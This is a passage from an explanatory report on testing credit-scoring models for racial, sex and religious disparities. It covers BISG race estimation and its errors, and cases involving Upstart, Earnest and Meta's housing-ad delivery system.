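Here *P*(*r* | *s*) is the share of people with surname *s* who belong to race *r*, and *P*(*g* | *r*) is the share of all people of race *r* who live in area *g*. The second is easily confused with the share of the area's residents who belong to race *r*, but using that share would count each group's overall size twice, because *P*(*r* | *s*) already reflects it.

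Suppose that 40 per cent of people with an applicant's surname are Black and 60 per cent are white, and that her neighbourhood is home to 6 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 1 of every 100,000 white Americans. Leaving out the common factor of 100,000, the calculation has three steps:

1. For Black, multiply 0.4 by 6 to get 2.4.
2. For white, multiply 0.6 by 1 to get 0.6.
3. Divide 2.4 by the total of 3.0, which gives an 80 per cent chance that she is Black.

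If she lived in a neighbourhood with 1 of every 100,000 Black Americans and 2 of every 100,000 white Americans, the same surname would give only a 25 per cent chance.

A variant called BIFSG also uses first names. It multiplies each product by the share of people of that race who have the applicant's first name. If the name is three times as common among Black Americans as among white Americans, the products in the first neighbourhood become 7.2 and 0.6, and the probability that the applicant is Black rises to 92 per cent.

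Both methods assume that names and addresses are unrelated among people of the same race, but relatives with the same surname often live near each other. The methods also rely on the racial make-up of an area's residents, which may differ from that of its loan applicants. *Evaluating Discrimination of AI and Algorithmic Lending Decisions* (Sandy, Chance and colleagues, 2025) examines about 500,000 North Carolina credit scores. To allow for this difference, it uses the racial make-up of each ZIP code's mortgage applicants as well as that of its residents.

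A test that compares areas without labeling individuals can be weak in court. In *Cherry v. Amoco Oil* (1980), a plaintiff plotted the company's acceptance rate for credit applications against the non-white share of each Atlanta ZIP code. The federal trial court held that this did not establish even an initial case of discrimination.

### Sex and religion

Analysts usually estimate sex from first names. The Social Security Administration publishes how many boys and girls received each name each year. If 1,900 of the 2,000 babies with a certain name in 1985 were girls, an applicant with that name and birth year has a 95 per cent chance of being female. The year matters because some names, such as Leslie, were once given mostly to boys and later mostly to girls. The method works less well for immigrants whose names are rare among people born in the United States. Lenders can also learn the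 sex of some applicants from application forms that offer an optional title such as Ms. or Mr.

No comparable standard method exists for religion. The US census does not ask about it, so there are no official tables of religion by surname or neighbourhood. Lenders also have no records against which to check an estimate. Names indicate ancestry better than religion. For example, many Sikhs and many Hindus have the surname Singh.

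The problem is worse for small groups. Suppose 50 of the hypothetical lender's 10,000 applicants are Sikh, and a list of typical names flags 45 of them but also flags 1 per cent of everyone else, or about 100 people. Fewer than a third of the flagged applicants would be Sikh. A voluntary question in a self-test would be more reliable, though the lender might need several years of applications to get enough answers.

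### Errors that hide a disparity

Suppose the hypothetical lender labels each applicant with the more likely race. Of the applicants it labels Black, 75 per cent are Black, and of those it labels white, 95 per cent are white. With 2,000 Black and 8,000 white applicants, this means that it labels about 2,143 people Black and misses 393 Black applicants. Suppose also that the errors are unrelated to approval, so that a mislabelled applicant is as likely to get a loan as anyone else of the same race. The apparent approval rates are then

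Labelled Black: 0.75 × 54 + 0.25 × 70 = 58 per cent

Labelled white: 0.95 × 70 + 0.05 × 54 = 69.2 per cent

| | True race | Estimated race |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rate, Black applicants | 54% | 58% |
| Approval rate, white applicants | 70% | 69.2% |
| Gap | 16 points | 11.2 points |
| Adverse impact ratio | 0.77 | 0.84 |
| *z* | 13.6 | 9.8 |

The lender fails the four-fifths rule on the true figures but passes it on the estimated ones. A significance test would still detect the gap because the sample is large. The estimates understate the disparity much more for the Sikh applicants. If the lender approved 40 per cent of Sikhs and 67 per cent of everyone else, the true ratio would be 0.60 but the estimated ratio would be about 0.88.

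These error rates are realistic. Xin and colleagues applied the first-name variant to 1.85 million North Carolina voters who had stated their race. It was correct for 73.9 per cent of the voters it labelled Black and 86.1 per cent of those it labelled white. It labelled almost a third of all Black voters white. If it made the same errors on the hypothetical lender's Black and white applicants, the lender's ratio would also appear as 0.84.

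If the lender knew its error rates, it could correct the result. Random errors multiply the true gap by 0.75 + 0.95 − 1, or 0.70, so dividing the measured gap of 11.2 points by 0.70 gives the true gap of 16 points. To learn the rates, the lender would have to ask some applicants their race. The National Community Reinvestment Coalition's *Statement on the Need for an Interpretive Rule* argued for letting lenders collect such data for self-tests, partly so they could check BISG against their own borrowers.

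A survey might make BISG unnecessary. If 1,000 randomly chosen applicants all answered, and 200 of them were Black, the lender could estimate the gap to within about 8 percentage points without guessing anyone's race. In practice some applicants would refuse, and they might differ from those who answered.

### Errors that depend on who gets a loan

*Fairness Under Unawareness* (Chen, Kallus and colleagues, 2018) shows how estimated race can also exaggerate a gap. Its example has two groups, called white and Black here. A rich neighbourhood has 70 white and 30 Black applicants, and a poor one has 30 white and 70 Black applicants. A lender approves everyone in the rich neighbourhood and nobody in the poor one, so the true approval rates are 70 per cent for white applicants and 30 per cent for Black applicants, a gap of 40 points. An analyst who knows only the applicants' addresses labels everyone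 in the rich neighbourhood white and everyone in the poor one Black, and finds a gap of 100 points.

Location determines both the race the analyst assigns to each applicant and the loan decision, so the errors are no longer random. The analyst mislabels exactly those Black applicants who got loans and those white applicants who didn't.

Chen and colleagues found the same pattern in about 17 million real mortgage applications from 2011 and 2012 that recorded applicants' stated race. Because the public records contain no names, they estimated race from the census tract alone. They labelled an applicant only if the probability for one race exceeded a threshold. This overstated the gaps in approval rates between white applicants and Black or Hispanic applicants, mostly because minority applicants in areas dominated by their own group had lower approval rates than those who lived elsewhere. Raising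 the threshold made the labels more certain but increased the overstatement. At a threshold of 0.9, the method left 63 per cent of the applications without a label.

They proposed using the probabilities as weights instead. An applicant with an 80 per cent chance of being Black counts as 0.8 of a Black applicant and 0.2 of a white one. In the two-neighbourhood example, this gives the true gap. In large samples, the weighted estimate is accurate if approval is unrelated to race among people with the same name and address (or whatever else the analyst uses to estimate race). In the real mortgage data, that condition failed and the weighted estimates understated the gaps.

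The method could badly understate the disparity in a score that uses photographs. Suppose a second lender's model recognises race from faces and approves 80 per cent of white applicants and 60 per cent of Black applicants in both neighbourhoods, a true gap of 20 points. Overall approval rates are 74 per cent in the rich neighbourhood and 66 per cent in the poor one, so labels based on addresses show a gap of only 8 points, and weights show about 3. Adding surnames would help, but the model could still distinguish Black and white neighbours who share a surname. The method is therefore least reliable for the proxies that matter most here, which reveal race more precisely than names and addresses do.

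### Bounds instead of a single figure

Kallus, Mao and Zhou (2019), in *Assessing Algorithmic Fairness with Unobserved Protected Class Using Data Combination*, calculate the full range of disparities consistent with the available data. In general, the data cannot narrow this range to one number, no matter how many applicants the lender has.

The idea is simple for one neighbourhood. If a share *a* of its applicants got loans and a share *b* are Black, the share who are both Black and approved must lie between

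max(0, *a* + *b* − 1) and min(*a*, *b*)

In the second lender's rich neighbourhood, 74 of 100 applicants got loans and 30 of the 100 are Black. Only 70 applicants are not Black, so at least 4 Black applicants must have got loans, and at most 30 did. In the poor neighbourhood, between 36 and 66 Black applicants got loans. In total, between 40 and 96 of the 100 Black applicants got loans, so the gap in approval rates could be anything from 60 points in favour of white applicants to 52 points in favour of Black applicants.

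| | True gap | Gap using labels | Gap using weights | Bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lender, which decides by neighbourhood | 40 | 100 | 40 | Exactly 40 |
| Second lender, which recognises faces | 20 | 8 | 3 | −52 to 60 |

Bounds this wide would not help a plaintiff prove a disparity, but they also mean the second lender cannot cite its 3-point gap as evidence that there is little disparity. The bounds narrow when the analyst can divide applicants into groups that are nearly all one race. For example, if 95 of the 100 applicants in a group are Black and 60 of the 100 get loans, the Black approval rate must lie between about 58 and 63 per cent.

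### Regression audits

Besides comparing raw approval rates, regulators and lenders often run a regression to compare applicants of different races after adjusting for other characteristics, such as income. Xin and colleagues show that when race is estimated, misclassification turns each group's coefficient into a weighted average of the true effects for everyone given that label. The same arithmetic turned 54 per cent into 58. On its own, this averaging usually moves the estimates for minority groups towards the estimate for the majority.

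Their data show that other errors can more than offset this. They matched the North Carolina voters to average car insurance prices by ZIP code, age and sex. Using stated race, Black voters faced prices $2.66 a month higher than white voters. Averaging the true effects alone would have reduced the difference to $1.71, but the regression on estimated race gave $3.42 because the errors were related to local prices. After adjusting for age, sex and local income, poverty and unemployment, the difference was still larger with estimated race ($2.27) than with stated race ($1.74).

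This is an unusually hard case for the method, because the prices depended only on ZIP code, age and sex, and the method uses location to estimate race. A lender that relies mainly on bank data might see smaller distortions. Earlier findings disagree on the direction of the error. As Xin and colleagues recount, two studies of mortgage data found that BISG exaggerated racial gaps, while Greenwald, Howell and colleagues (2024) found that it understated gaps in loan approvals when they compared its estimates with race as judged from images.

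A disparity estimated with BISG may understate or overstate the true one, so a plaintiff and a lender could each cite research to dismiss an unwelcome result.

### Labels from photographs and posts

A lender that collects social media profiles could try to label applicants from those instead. Models can use such data to rank people well by how likely they are to be of a given race or sex, but many of the resulting labels can still be wrong. If the hypothetical lender used the Facebook Likes model of Kosinski and colleagues, only about 64 per cent of the applicants it labelled Black would be Black, because the lender has four times as many white applicants as Black ones. That is no better than the result from names and addresses in North Carolina. Combining profiles with names and addresses would probably work better than using either alone.

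Social media profiles may be the only source of data on applicants' religion, apart from asking them. But a photograph with a headscarf or a post about Lent identifies mainly people who are observant and public about it. If the model gives these people lower scores than others of their faith, labels based on profiles will exaggerate the disparity for the whole group.

A person may also identify as Black or Hispanic without looking so to a stranger or a model. Regulation B already accepts judgments based on appearance for mortgages, even over video, when the applicant declines to answer. The small-business rule of 2023 instead required lenders to rely on the applicant's own answer, according to NCRC's *Review of Section 1071 Data Points*. Perceived race has some advantages for auditing photographs, because a model that marks down dark skin reacts to what is in the picture. Stated race is better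 for measuring the approval gap, which concerns the score's effect on all members of the group, including those whose race strangers misjudge.

An applicant who shares photographs to get a loan has not agreed to let the lender guess her religion, and a leaked list of applicants' presumed religions could do harm even if every guess were wrong. The disclosures for self-tests are a partial model. In them, lenders tell applicants that answering is voluntary and, where it applies, that the lender will record some details from their appearance or surname if they decline. A lender could give similar notice and let people opt out. It would also have to keep its guesses about applicants' race or religion out of the credit model, because Regulation B forbids considering either "in any aspect of a credit transaction" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2017).

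The most serious technical problem is circularity, which arises when the auditor takes race labels from the same representation of photographs that the credit model uses. Suppose this representation classifies three quarters of Black applicants and one in twelve white applicants as Black, and the model approves 48 per cent of the people classified as Black and 72 per cent of everyone else. The true approval rates are then 54 per cent for Black applicants and 70 per cent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.77. The audit will show 48 and 72 per cent, a ratio of 0.67, because it groups applicants by the model's classification instead of their actual race. The audit can also understate the disparity, because it counts Black applicants as white if the representation does not classify them as Black. If the model refuses these applicants because of the dialect in their posts, the audit records the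 refusals as refusals of white applicants.

Using the same signal can sometimes be appropriate, though. Chen and colleagues showed that weights are accurate if the race estimate uses everything that determines the decision, which for this lender would include the photographs. About 69 per cent of the applicants whom the representation registers as Black are Black, compared with about 6 per cent of the rest. Weighting by those probabilities gives exactly 54 and 70 per cent.

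However, the probabilities have to be correct for this lender's own applicants, and census tables don't show how likely a person in a photograph is to be of a given race. The lender would need a sample of applicants who had stated their race, and a new sample whenever it retrained the model or its applicant pool changed.

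## Audits, settlements and interviews at working lenders

Outsiders have rarely tested a working lender's model for disparate impact, because lenders treat their models and loan records as trade secrets. Almost all the public evidence comes from companies that agreed to cooperate or settled with a government. There seems to be no public audit of a credit score built on social media data. The closest evidence is about lenders that judged applicants partly by their colleges, and the system that chose which Facebook users saw housing ads.

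### Upstart's model and its outside monitor

Upstart runs an online platform that approves and prices personal loans for banks and investors. Its model uses data on applicants' education, among many other things, to predict default as well as early repayment, which reduces the interest a lender collects. In February 2020 the Student Borrower Protection Center, an advocacy group, concluded that Upstart charged people who had attended historically Black colleges and Hispanic-serving institutions more than otherwise similar applicants. Upstart disputed this. In December 2020 the company, the center and the NAACP Legal Defense Fund agreed that Relman Colfax, a civil rights law firm, would test the model and publish its findings. The firm's team included BLDS, now a plaintiff in the challenge to the CFPB's 2026 rule.

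Upstart changed its use of education data before any testing began. According to Relman Colfax's *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2024), the last of four reports, the company had grouped colleges by their students' average admission test scores. It switched to graduates' average income and adjusted the figures so that minority-serving colleges as a group had the same average as other colleges. For example, if graduates earn $40,000 on average at minority-serving colleges and $50,000 elsewhere, the model treats a minority-serving college whose graduates earn $44,000 like a college outside that group whose graduates earn $55,000, because each is 10 per cent above its group's average.

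This removes the average gap between the two groups of colleges but keeps the differences within each group. It also considers a college's racial make-up to help its graduates. A lender that did this today would have some reason to worry about the 2026 amendment to Regulation B, which forbids proxies meant to advantage or harm a group.

The monitor then tested whether any single variable was a close proxy, meaning that it predicted repayment solely or largely because it correlated with a protected attribute. It found no evidence of this for race, national origin, sex or age. Some variables revealed whether a borrower was 62 or older, as measures of time often do. Upstart limits this by capping such variables. For example, a lender can treat every account open for more than ten years as exactly ten years old, so that account age doesn't distinguish a borrower of 45 from one of 75.

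Relman Colfax acknowledged that its method could not detect proxies that form inside the model when variables combine. The clean result is therefore little evidence that the model has no such proxies.

The monitor considered a gap in approval rates large enough to investigate if it was statistically significant and the adverse impact ratio was below 0.90, a stricter threshold than the four-fifths rule. Only the ratio for Black applicants was below 0.90, in data from 2021 and again in early 2022. Differences in interest rates were too small to meet the monitor's threshold, a standardised mean difference of 0.30. Upstart called the approval gap "an industry-wide challenge driven by decades of racial inequities" in a statement quoted in National Mortgage News' *Upstart says it's improving AI models after report finds race approval disparities*.

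Upstart's model passed the proxy review but failed the comparison of outcomes, so a lender that checked only a list of suspicious variables would have found no reason to investigate.

### The dispute over a fairer model

The monitor, Relman Colfax, searched for alternatives by dropping some variables and changing the model's settings. Its third report, *Fair Lending Monitorship of Upstart Network's Lending Model* (2022), describes two of the results. The first row of the table uses Upstart's confidential measure of error, which covers both default and early repayment.

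| Compared with Upstart's model | Model 2 | Model 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction error | 4.8 points worse | 15.3 points worse |
| Adverse impact ratio for Black applicants | Higher | Higher still, and at least 0.90 |
| Applicants accepting a loan | 3.7% more | 10.5% more |
| Estimated profit for banks and investors | 3.6% lower | 12.2% lower |

Whether either model was legally a less discriminatory alternative depends on how much accuracy a lender must give up. Under the old commentary to Regulation B, the test was whether the lender's need could "reasonably be achieved as well" by other means, and no court had applied that phrase to a case like this one.

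The monitor based its answer on the uncertainty in Upstart's own model. Upstart divides its past loans into parts, trains the model on all but one part, measures its error on the part left out, and repeats this for every part. The error differs from part to part, and the monitor calculated that with five parts the average error was uncertain by about 10 points in either direction. The monitor argued that since Upstart was willing to use a model whose performance might vary by that much, it could hardly reject another model for being 4.8 points worse. The monitor would probably have recommended Model 2, but not Model 4.

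Upstart replied that the right comparison is between the two models on the same loans. Some invented figures show why the methods can disagree.

| Part of the data | Error of current model | Error of alternative | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 480 | 483 | 3 |
| 2 | 490 | 497 | 7 |
| 3 | 500 | 505 | 5 |
| 4 | 510 | 514 | 4 |
| 5 | 520 | 526 | 6 |
| Average | 500 | 505 | 5 |

The current model's error varies enough that the standard error of its average is about 7 points. The alternative is only 5 points worse, so the monitor would accept it. But the alternative is worse on every part of the data, and the standard error of the *difference* is 0.7 points, so Upstart would conclude that the alternative is less accurate.

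Upstart has the better statistical argument. Both models do badly on the same difficult loans, so the uncertainty in one model's average error is weak evidence of how the two compare. The monitor's range also depends on how the lender tests its model. With 15 measurements instead of five, the range would shrink to about 5 points, and Model 2 would only just fall inside it.

But a real difference can still be too small to matter, and the monitor's argument is stronger on this point. The original model was built to minimise this error, so almost any alternative will score slightly worse. If that were enough to reject an alternative, lenders would "rarely if ever" adopt a fairer model, as Relman Colfax put it. In one experiment, the monitor trained two simplified models on loans made before December 2018. The fairer one was 8.9 points worse on other loans from the same period but only 0.4 points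 worse on loans from early 2019. The result is suggestive but not conclusive, because the monitor had used later data to choose which variables to remove.

A limit stated in money would be easier to defend than either method. Banks and investors would lose an estimated 3.6 per cent in profit under Model 2, which is a real objection to it. But the estimate assumes that Upstart's existing predictions were exactly right, which makes any other model look less profitable.

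Nobody had to resolve the question, because Upstart updated its model before the monitor had finished. The monitor therefore recommended the method instead of Model 2, and Upstart declined. The company adopted most of the other recommendations, including the 0.90 threshold for starting a search. Citing the cost, it planned to use its most advanced technique for reducing disparities only when the ratio fell below 0.80. It also offered to design a programme with lower rates for disadvantaged borrowers, but the monitor and the two advocacy groups declined to endorse it.

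The public knows how the monitor, Relman Colfax, tested Upstart but not whether the approval gap narrowed afterwards. When the monitorship ended in March 2024, the firm had not verified Upstart's claims about its new methods. Upstart had also agreed to the testing, which a lender with more to hide presumably would not have done, and had a say in what the monitor could publish.

### Earnest and the college default rate

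After an investigation, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement in July 2025 with Earnest, a student loan company, over its underwriting. *AG Campbell Announces $2.5 Million Settlement With Student Loan Lender* (Massachusetts Attorney General's Office, 2025) singles out one variable, the cohort default rate, the average rate at which a college's former students default on their loans.

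Like a score based on a social graph, this variable makes an applicant's result depend on what other people did, in this case students she may never have met. Earnest used the rate in its refinancing model until September 2017, according to the *Assurance of Discontinuance* from the Massachusetts Attorney General's Office. The attorney general alleged that this made Black and Hispanic applicants more likely than white applicants to be penalised in approvals and loan terms.

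Earnest denied the allegations and settled without admitting any of them. The settlement contains no approval rates, so nobody outside the case can calculate an adverse impact ratio or check how much of the gap the variable caused. No court considered whether the variable predicted repayment well enough to justify its use, so the settlement shows only that a state was prepared to challenge it.

Some of the other allegations concern problems that a social media score would make worse. The attorney general alleged that Earnest never tested its models for disparate impact, and that it designed a later model partly to reproduce earlier lending decisions, some of which reflected underwriters' personal judgments about careers and degrees. A model trained this way can learn an underwriter's bias even if it has no data on race.

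Earnest's adverse action notices were allegedly inaccurate too. Staff chose the reasons for a refusal from a menu that left out some of the education variables in the model, so when the true reason was missing, they picked another. Sometimes the software that generated reasons automatically found none, and an employee had to guess why the model had refused the applicant. A lender using a learned representation would face the same difficulty with almost every refusal, because the numbers in the representation have no names to list on a menu.

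Earnest agreed to stop using the cohort default rate and college rankings, to test its models every year, and to use methods that ensure its credit models are interpretable. The last requirement would be hard to meet with a model that takes raw text and photographs as input.

The settlement also forbids Earnest from asking applicants for access to "any social media account" as part of a loan application, although none of the allegations mentions social media. The clause would stop Earnest from using Lenddo's old method of collecting data, but it covers only requests to applicants and does not bar the company from buying the same information or reading public profiles.

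The attorney general brought the case under the state's consumer protection law. Some of the claims rest on ECOA violations, a basis the CFPB's rule has since weakened. The claim that Earnest acted unfairly by failing to test its models does not depend on ECOA in the same way, so the state could probably bring it again.

### A profit-based audit

In their December 2025 audit, Coots and colleagues used a different measure of discrimination. They tested whether loans were equally profitable across groups, a test the economist Gary Becker proposed. An unnamed online lending platform gave them data on 79,251 three-year personal loans from 2019, including monthly repayments and all the variables in its underwriting model.

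Suppose a lender makes one-year loans of $1,000 to 100 people in each of two groups. It charges the first group 20 per cent interest, and ten of them repay nothing. The other 90 repay $1,200 each, or $108,000 in total, so the lender earns 8 per cent. It charges the second group 14 per cent, and four of them repay nothing. The other 96 repay $109,440 in total, so the lender earns 9.4 per cent. The second group pays more relative to its risk, even though its interest rate is lower. If the lender had priced both groups accurately, the returns should have been about the same.

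Comparing default rates alone would be less informative. If a lender approved everyone with a default risk below 10 per cent, most approved applicants might have a risk of 2 per cent in one group and 8 per cent in another. The groups' default rates would then differ even though everyone faced the same cutoff.

Coots and colleagues found that the platform earned an annual return of 7.7 per cent on loans to Black borrowers, compared with 8.3 to 8.8 per cent on loans to white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers. It earned 9.1 per cent on loans to women and 8.3 per cent on loans to men. By this measure, the platform undercharged Black borrowers and overcharged women.

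The platform aimed for higher returns from Black borrowers and from men than from most other groups, because it sought more profit on riskier loans, so its lower earnings from both groups were unintended. Differences in how people shopped for loans did not seem to explain the gaps. The most likely cause was miscalibration. If a calibrated model gives 1,000 people a 10 per cent risk of default, about 100 of them should default. The platform withheld its risk score, so the researchers trained a substitute on the same variables. The errors mentioned earlier, which understated Black borrowers' risk and overstated women's, come from that substitute. The platform's prices suggest the same errors, since among people paying the same interest rate, Black borrowers defaulted more often than white borrowers, and women less often than men.

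Correcting the errors by adding estimated race and gender would have reduced the approval rate for Black applicants by 3 percentage points and raised their average interest rate by 0.8 points. The correction would therefore have lowered their adverse impact ratio but narrowed the profit gap. Used separately, the two measures would have led regulators to opposite conclusions.

This matters for social media data because, if a race field can make returns more equal, a photograph that reveals race probably can too. A lender whose model learned to recognise Black applicants and raise their predicted risk could do better on the profit test than one whose model lacked that information. The test can show that a lender charges a group too much for its risk, but it is a poor way to look for proxies because an accurate proxy can improve the result.

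The researchers also note that the test would miss a lender that refused Black applicants at random but charged the rest a fair price. Its profits would look normal, because people who never got a loan generate none. The test also relied on race estimated from names and addresses, which introduces errors, and on data from a single platform that chose to share it.

In the audit, adding estimated race and gender raised the AUC only from 0.665 to 0.667, a change well within the margin of error. This result is useful for judging claims of accuracy. If social media data improved a similar model's AUC by two points, race and gender could hardly account for all of the gain.

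Coots and colleagues argue that courts have accepted only creditworthiness as a justification for disparities in lending. Upstart's monitor, Relman Colfax, had assumed that predicting early repayment would probably count as well. But when it compared only how well the models predicted default, Model 2 was practically indistinguishable from Upstart's own model. If a court accepted only creditworthiness, Upstart's main objection to Model 2 would largely disappear.

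### Facebook's housing advertisements

The closest case on social media features concerned advertising rather than credit scoring. In June 2022 the Justice Department sued Meta under the FHA over how Facebook delivered housing advertisements, and settled the case simultaneously. The department's *Justice Department Secures Groundbreaking Settlement Agreement* says the complaint challenged the algorithms that decided which users received the ads. Meta denied wrongdoing and paid a civil penalty of $115,054, the legal maximum (Reuters, 2022).

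One target of the case was Special Ad Audience, a tool that let advertisers reach what IoT World Today's *Meta Unveils New Ad Algorithms to Settle DOJ Lawsuit* calls "lookalike audiences". An advertiser using this kind of tool supplies a list of people, such as past customers, and the system finds other users who resemble them. If a landlord's past tenants are mostly white, the users who most resemble them will tend to be white too, even if the system doesn't use race. A credit model that compares applicants' profiles with those of past borrowers who repaid could produce a disparity in a similar way.

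Meta stopped offering the tool for housing ads and built the Variance Reduction System. According to the Department of Justice's *United States v. Meta Platforms, Inc.*, the system addresses disparities that Meta's personalisation algorithms cause. It compares the people who see an ad with the larger audience eligible to see it, and is designed to reduce differences by sex and estimated race. For example, if women are 50 per cent of the eligible audience but 42 per cent of those who see the ad, the difference is 8 percentage points.

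The settlement set one target for the share of ads within a difference of 10 per cent and another for the share within 5 per cent. The consulting firm Guidehouse checked the results. The table gives its early figures for ads that Facebook had shown at least 300 times.

| Difference between eligible and actual audience | Share of ads required | Share of ads achieved |
|---|---|---|
| Sex, at most 10% | 80.6% | 87.6% |
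| Sex, at most 5% | 68.5% | 78.1% |
| Estimated race, at most 10% | 69.7% | 75.6% |
| Estimated race, at most 5% | 48.5% | 52.1% |

Meta met every target, but almost half of these ads still differed by more than 5 per cent on race. The targets rose over time, and Meta came to meet some of them only narrowly. In a later period, Guidehouse found that 81.3 per cent of ads were within 10 per cent on race, when the target required 80.1 per cent.

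Guidehouse's figures matched Meta's exactly, but Guidehouse was mainly checking Meta's calculations. It worked from a data set that Meta had supplied, and added artificial data because more detailed records were not available. According to Guidehouse, Meta estimated race with BISG and a cutoff of 50 per cent. Errors in those labels would therefore affect both sets of figures equally.

The system also takes the eligible audience as its starting point. If an advertiser chose an audience that was 90 per cent white, Meta could meet the target by showing the ad to a group that was also 90 per cent white. An adverse impact ratio has a similar weakness because it covers only people who applied. Relman Colfax warned lenders about this link between marketing and approval rates. Equal approval rates are weak evidence of fairness if marketing has already screened out disadvantaged applicants.

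Meta's *An Update on Our Ads Fairness Efforts* (2023) announced plans to extend the system beyond housing. The system changes who sees an advertisement until the audience has the right racial balance. A lender could not simply copy it for credit decisions, since adjusting approvals in the same way would mean treating individual applicants differently because of race.

Court oversight lasted until 27 June 2026, the date set in the Department of Justice's *Justice Department and Meta Platforms Inc. Reach Key Agreement*. It is unclear whether Meta has kept the system running since. The Department of Justice lists five compliance reports, the last covering the period to December 2024, so the public record of the system's performance stops well before the oversight ended.

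### What lenders do in practice

Interviews give a broader but less precise picture than these individual cases. Black and colleagues approached more than 100 people and interviewed 35 engineers, lawyers, regulators and outside vendors from dozens of organisations. Everyone they interviewed at a regulated lender described a team responsible for fair lending, but the work those teams did varied widely.

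Many lenders review variables using colour-coded lists, on which red variables are forbidden, yellow ones need further analysis, and green ones have a clear link to credit. Lenders agreed less about how large a disparity had to be before they acted on it. One lender compared a model's predictions with each group's past default rates, and considered the model low risk if it did not widen the existing gap. A model that had simply learned to recognise race would pass this test if its predictions for each race matched past default rates. Another lender often did not test models built on ordinary credit data, partly because it was not sure what it would change as a result.

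Most lenders that looked for a less discriminatory model used what they call a drop-one search. They remove one variable, retrain the model, check the disparity, put the variable back and try the next. This can work for a scorecard with a dozen items, but it fails when several inputs carry the same information, as photographs and text did in the earlier retraining example. It would also fail for a representation with 768 numbers, since dropping any one would change almost nothing. One interviewee who had worked both as a regulator and as an engineer called it an "old school method" that no longer works.

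A few lenders built thousands of candidate models and chose the fairest of those that performed within 1 or 2 per cent of the best. Others accepted no loss of performance. One vendor complained of modellers who treated a change in the sixth decimal place of AUC as meaningful. Some of the same firms let a model's performance slip by as much as 5 per cent over time before rebuilding it, which makes it hard for them to argue that a 1 per cent loss for fairness is intolerable.

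The tolerance could easily determine whether a lender keeps its social media data. Suppose photographs raise a model's AUC from 0.700 to 0.705, so that removing them would lower it by 0.7 per cent. A lender with a tolerance of 1 per cent would have to consider the model without photographs a workable alternative, while a lender with no tolerance would keep them, however large the disparity they caused.

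How lenders organised the work mattered as much as the techniques they used. Many kept demographic data away from the people who built their models, to avoid any suggestion that they used race in building them. Some modellers could not see the test results either. One engineer said colleagues "would just be told to change the model" without learning what was wrong with it. Another lender gave its modellers a tool that estimated bias but limited how often they could run it, because repeated runs might let them infer applicants' race. If the fair lending team found a better model, executives could still reject it and accept the legal risk.

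Most testing covered only race and sex. One engineer said firms had little interest in the other protected attributes because regulators seemed satisfied. Nothing in the interviews suggests that anyone tests for religion. BISG also gave lenders a reason not to ask borrowers about their race, even where the law allowed them to ask.

These accounts are probably somewhat flattering. Black and colleagues found many participants through their own professional contacts, and people with poor compliance programmes had little reason to volunteer. The study included no one from smaller lenders and no state regulators. It did not examine any models or loans, so it cannot show how much the testing reduced disparities.

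### Examinations without the test

Interviewees said that lenders tested their models less out of fear of lawsuits than out of concern about examinations, in which regulators visit a lender and ask to see its tests. One lawyer said that without the legal risk, "we wouldn't even do this review". The same lawyer's team documented its searches for alternatives mainly to avoid an unpleasant examination. A vendor who also knew the insurance industry saw no regular testing there; regulators had not required it.

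Applicants rarely have the evidence to sue, but an examiner can demand a lender's data without waiting for a complaint. Employment law has no real equivalent, because the EEOC acts almost entirely on complaints from workers.

Federal examiners have now stopped testing for disparate impact. Before it changed Regulation B, the CFPB announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". Black and colleagues point out that this essentially ended its reviews for disparate impact. If the interviewees were right about their employers' motives, many lenders will test less. The interviews took place too early to show whether this has happened.

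Some lenders may even see testing as a danger. One lawyer in the study pointed out that voluntary testing can create legal risk for a lender. An analysis of existing loan files is not privileged under Regulation B, so a plaintiff might obtain it and use it as evidence that the lender knew about a disparity.

Lenders still have reasons to keep testing, though. ECOA generally allows five years to bring a suit, so a lender that stops testing now is betting on what courts and a later administration will do. Mortgage lenders still face disparate impact claims under the FHA. Lenders that already have teams and software can also keep testing fairly cheaply, but a start-up with a new kind of score would have to build both without an examiner asking for them.

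Fair lending law covers institutions that extend credit, but Black and colleagues note that it does not cover vendors of credit scores. A company that sold a social media score, as Lenddo did, would therefore leave the testing to its customers, who might not have access to the model. In 2024, Relman Colfax recommended that federal examiners review outside developers' testing as well.

States could take over some of this work. Under its settlement, Earnest must review its own compliance, report to the Massachusetts attorney general and then file annual reports for three more years. The state can also demand the underlying data. But these duties apply to only one company, and the state imposed them only after an investigation. Routine examinations would cover lenders that nobody yet suspects.

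## Experiments in removing proxies and finding less discriminatory models

A lender that finds a disparity in its score can drop inputs, choose a different model, alter the inputs or edit the numbers inside the model. Researchers have tested all these remedies, mostly on public credit and census data. No one seems to have published a test of them on a credit score that uses social media profiles.

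### Dropping features and retraining

In Gillis's mortgage simulation, dropping race and its closest correlates narrowed the gap in predicted risk but did not close it. In *Debiasing Alternative Data for Credit Underwriting Using Causal Inference*, Lam (2024) examined how such removal affects accuracy. The model used data from a federal survey of mortgage borrowers to predict which loans would fall at least 60 days behind. The AUC fell noticeably when Lam dropped race and the 89 features, out of 1,012, whose correlation with being Black exceeded 0.05 in either direction. Lam reports no approval rates, so it is unclear whether Black applicants benefited.

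Lam's own remedy keeps all the features. The lender trains the model with race included, then scores every applicant as if they were white. In the earlier example of the musician's followers, following the musician makes no difference within either race, so a model trained with race gives it no weight. Scoring everyone as white then produces a predicted default rate of 10 per cent, the white rate, for followers and non-followers alike. This underestimates Black applicants' average risk of 15 per cent, but in Lam's test the method recovered most of the accuracy lost by dropping features.

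The method works only if applicants of different races share the same values of a feature. Lam gives the example of historically Black colleges, which have too few white graduates for the model to separate the effect of attending one from the effect of race. The problem is worse with photographs if a learned representation reveals race almost perfectly, because hardly any white applicants then have a representation typical of Black applicants, and the model must extrapolate to score one who does.

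### Why equally accurate models can have different disparities

Two models can make the same number of mistakes about different people. Suppose the hypothetical lender's model approves 1,080 of its 2,000 Black applicants and 5,600 of its 8,000 white applicants, an adverse impact ratio of 0.77. A second model approves 200 more Black applicants and 200 fewer white applicants. All 400 would have repaid, so the second model makes as many mistakes as the first, but its approval rates are 64 per cent for Black applicants and 67.5 per cent for white applicants, a ratio of 0.95. The 200 white applicants who lose their loans may object to the change.

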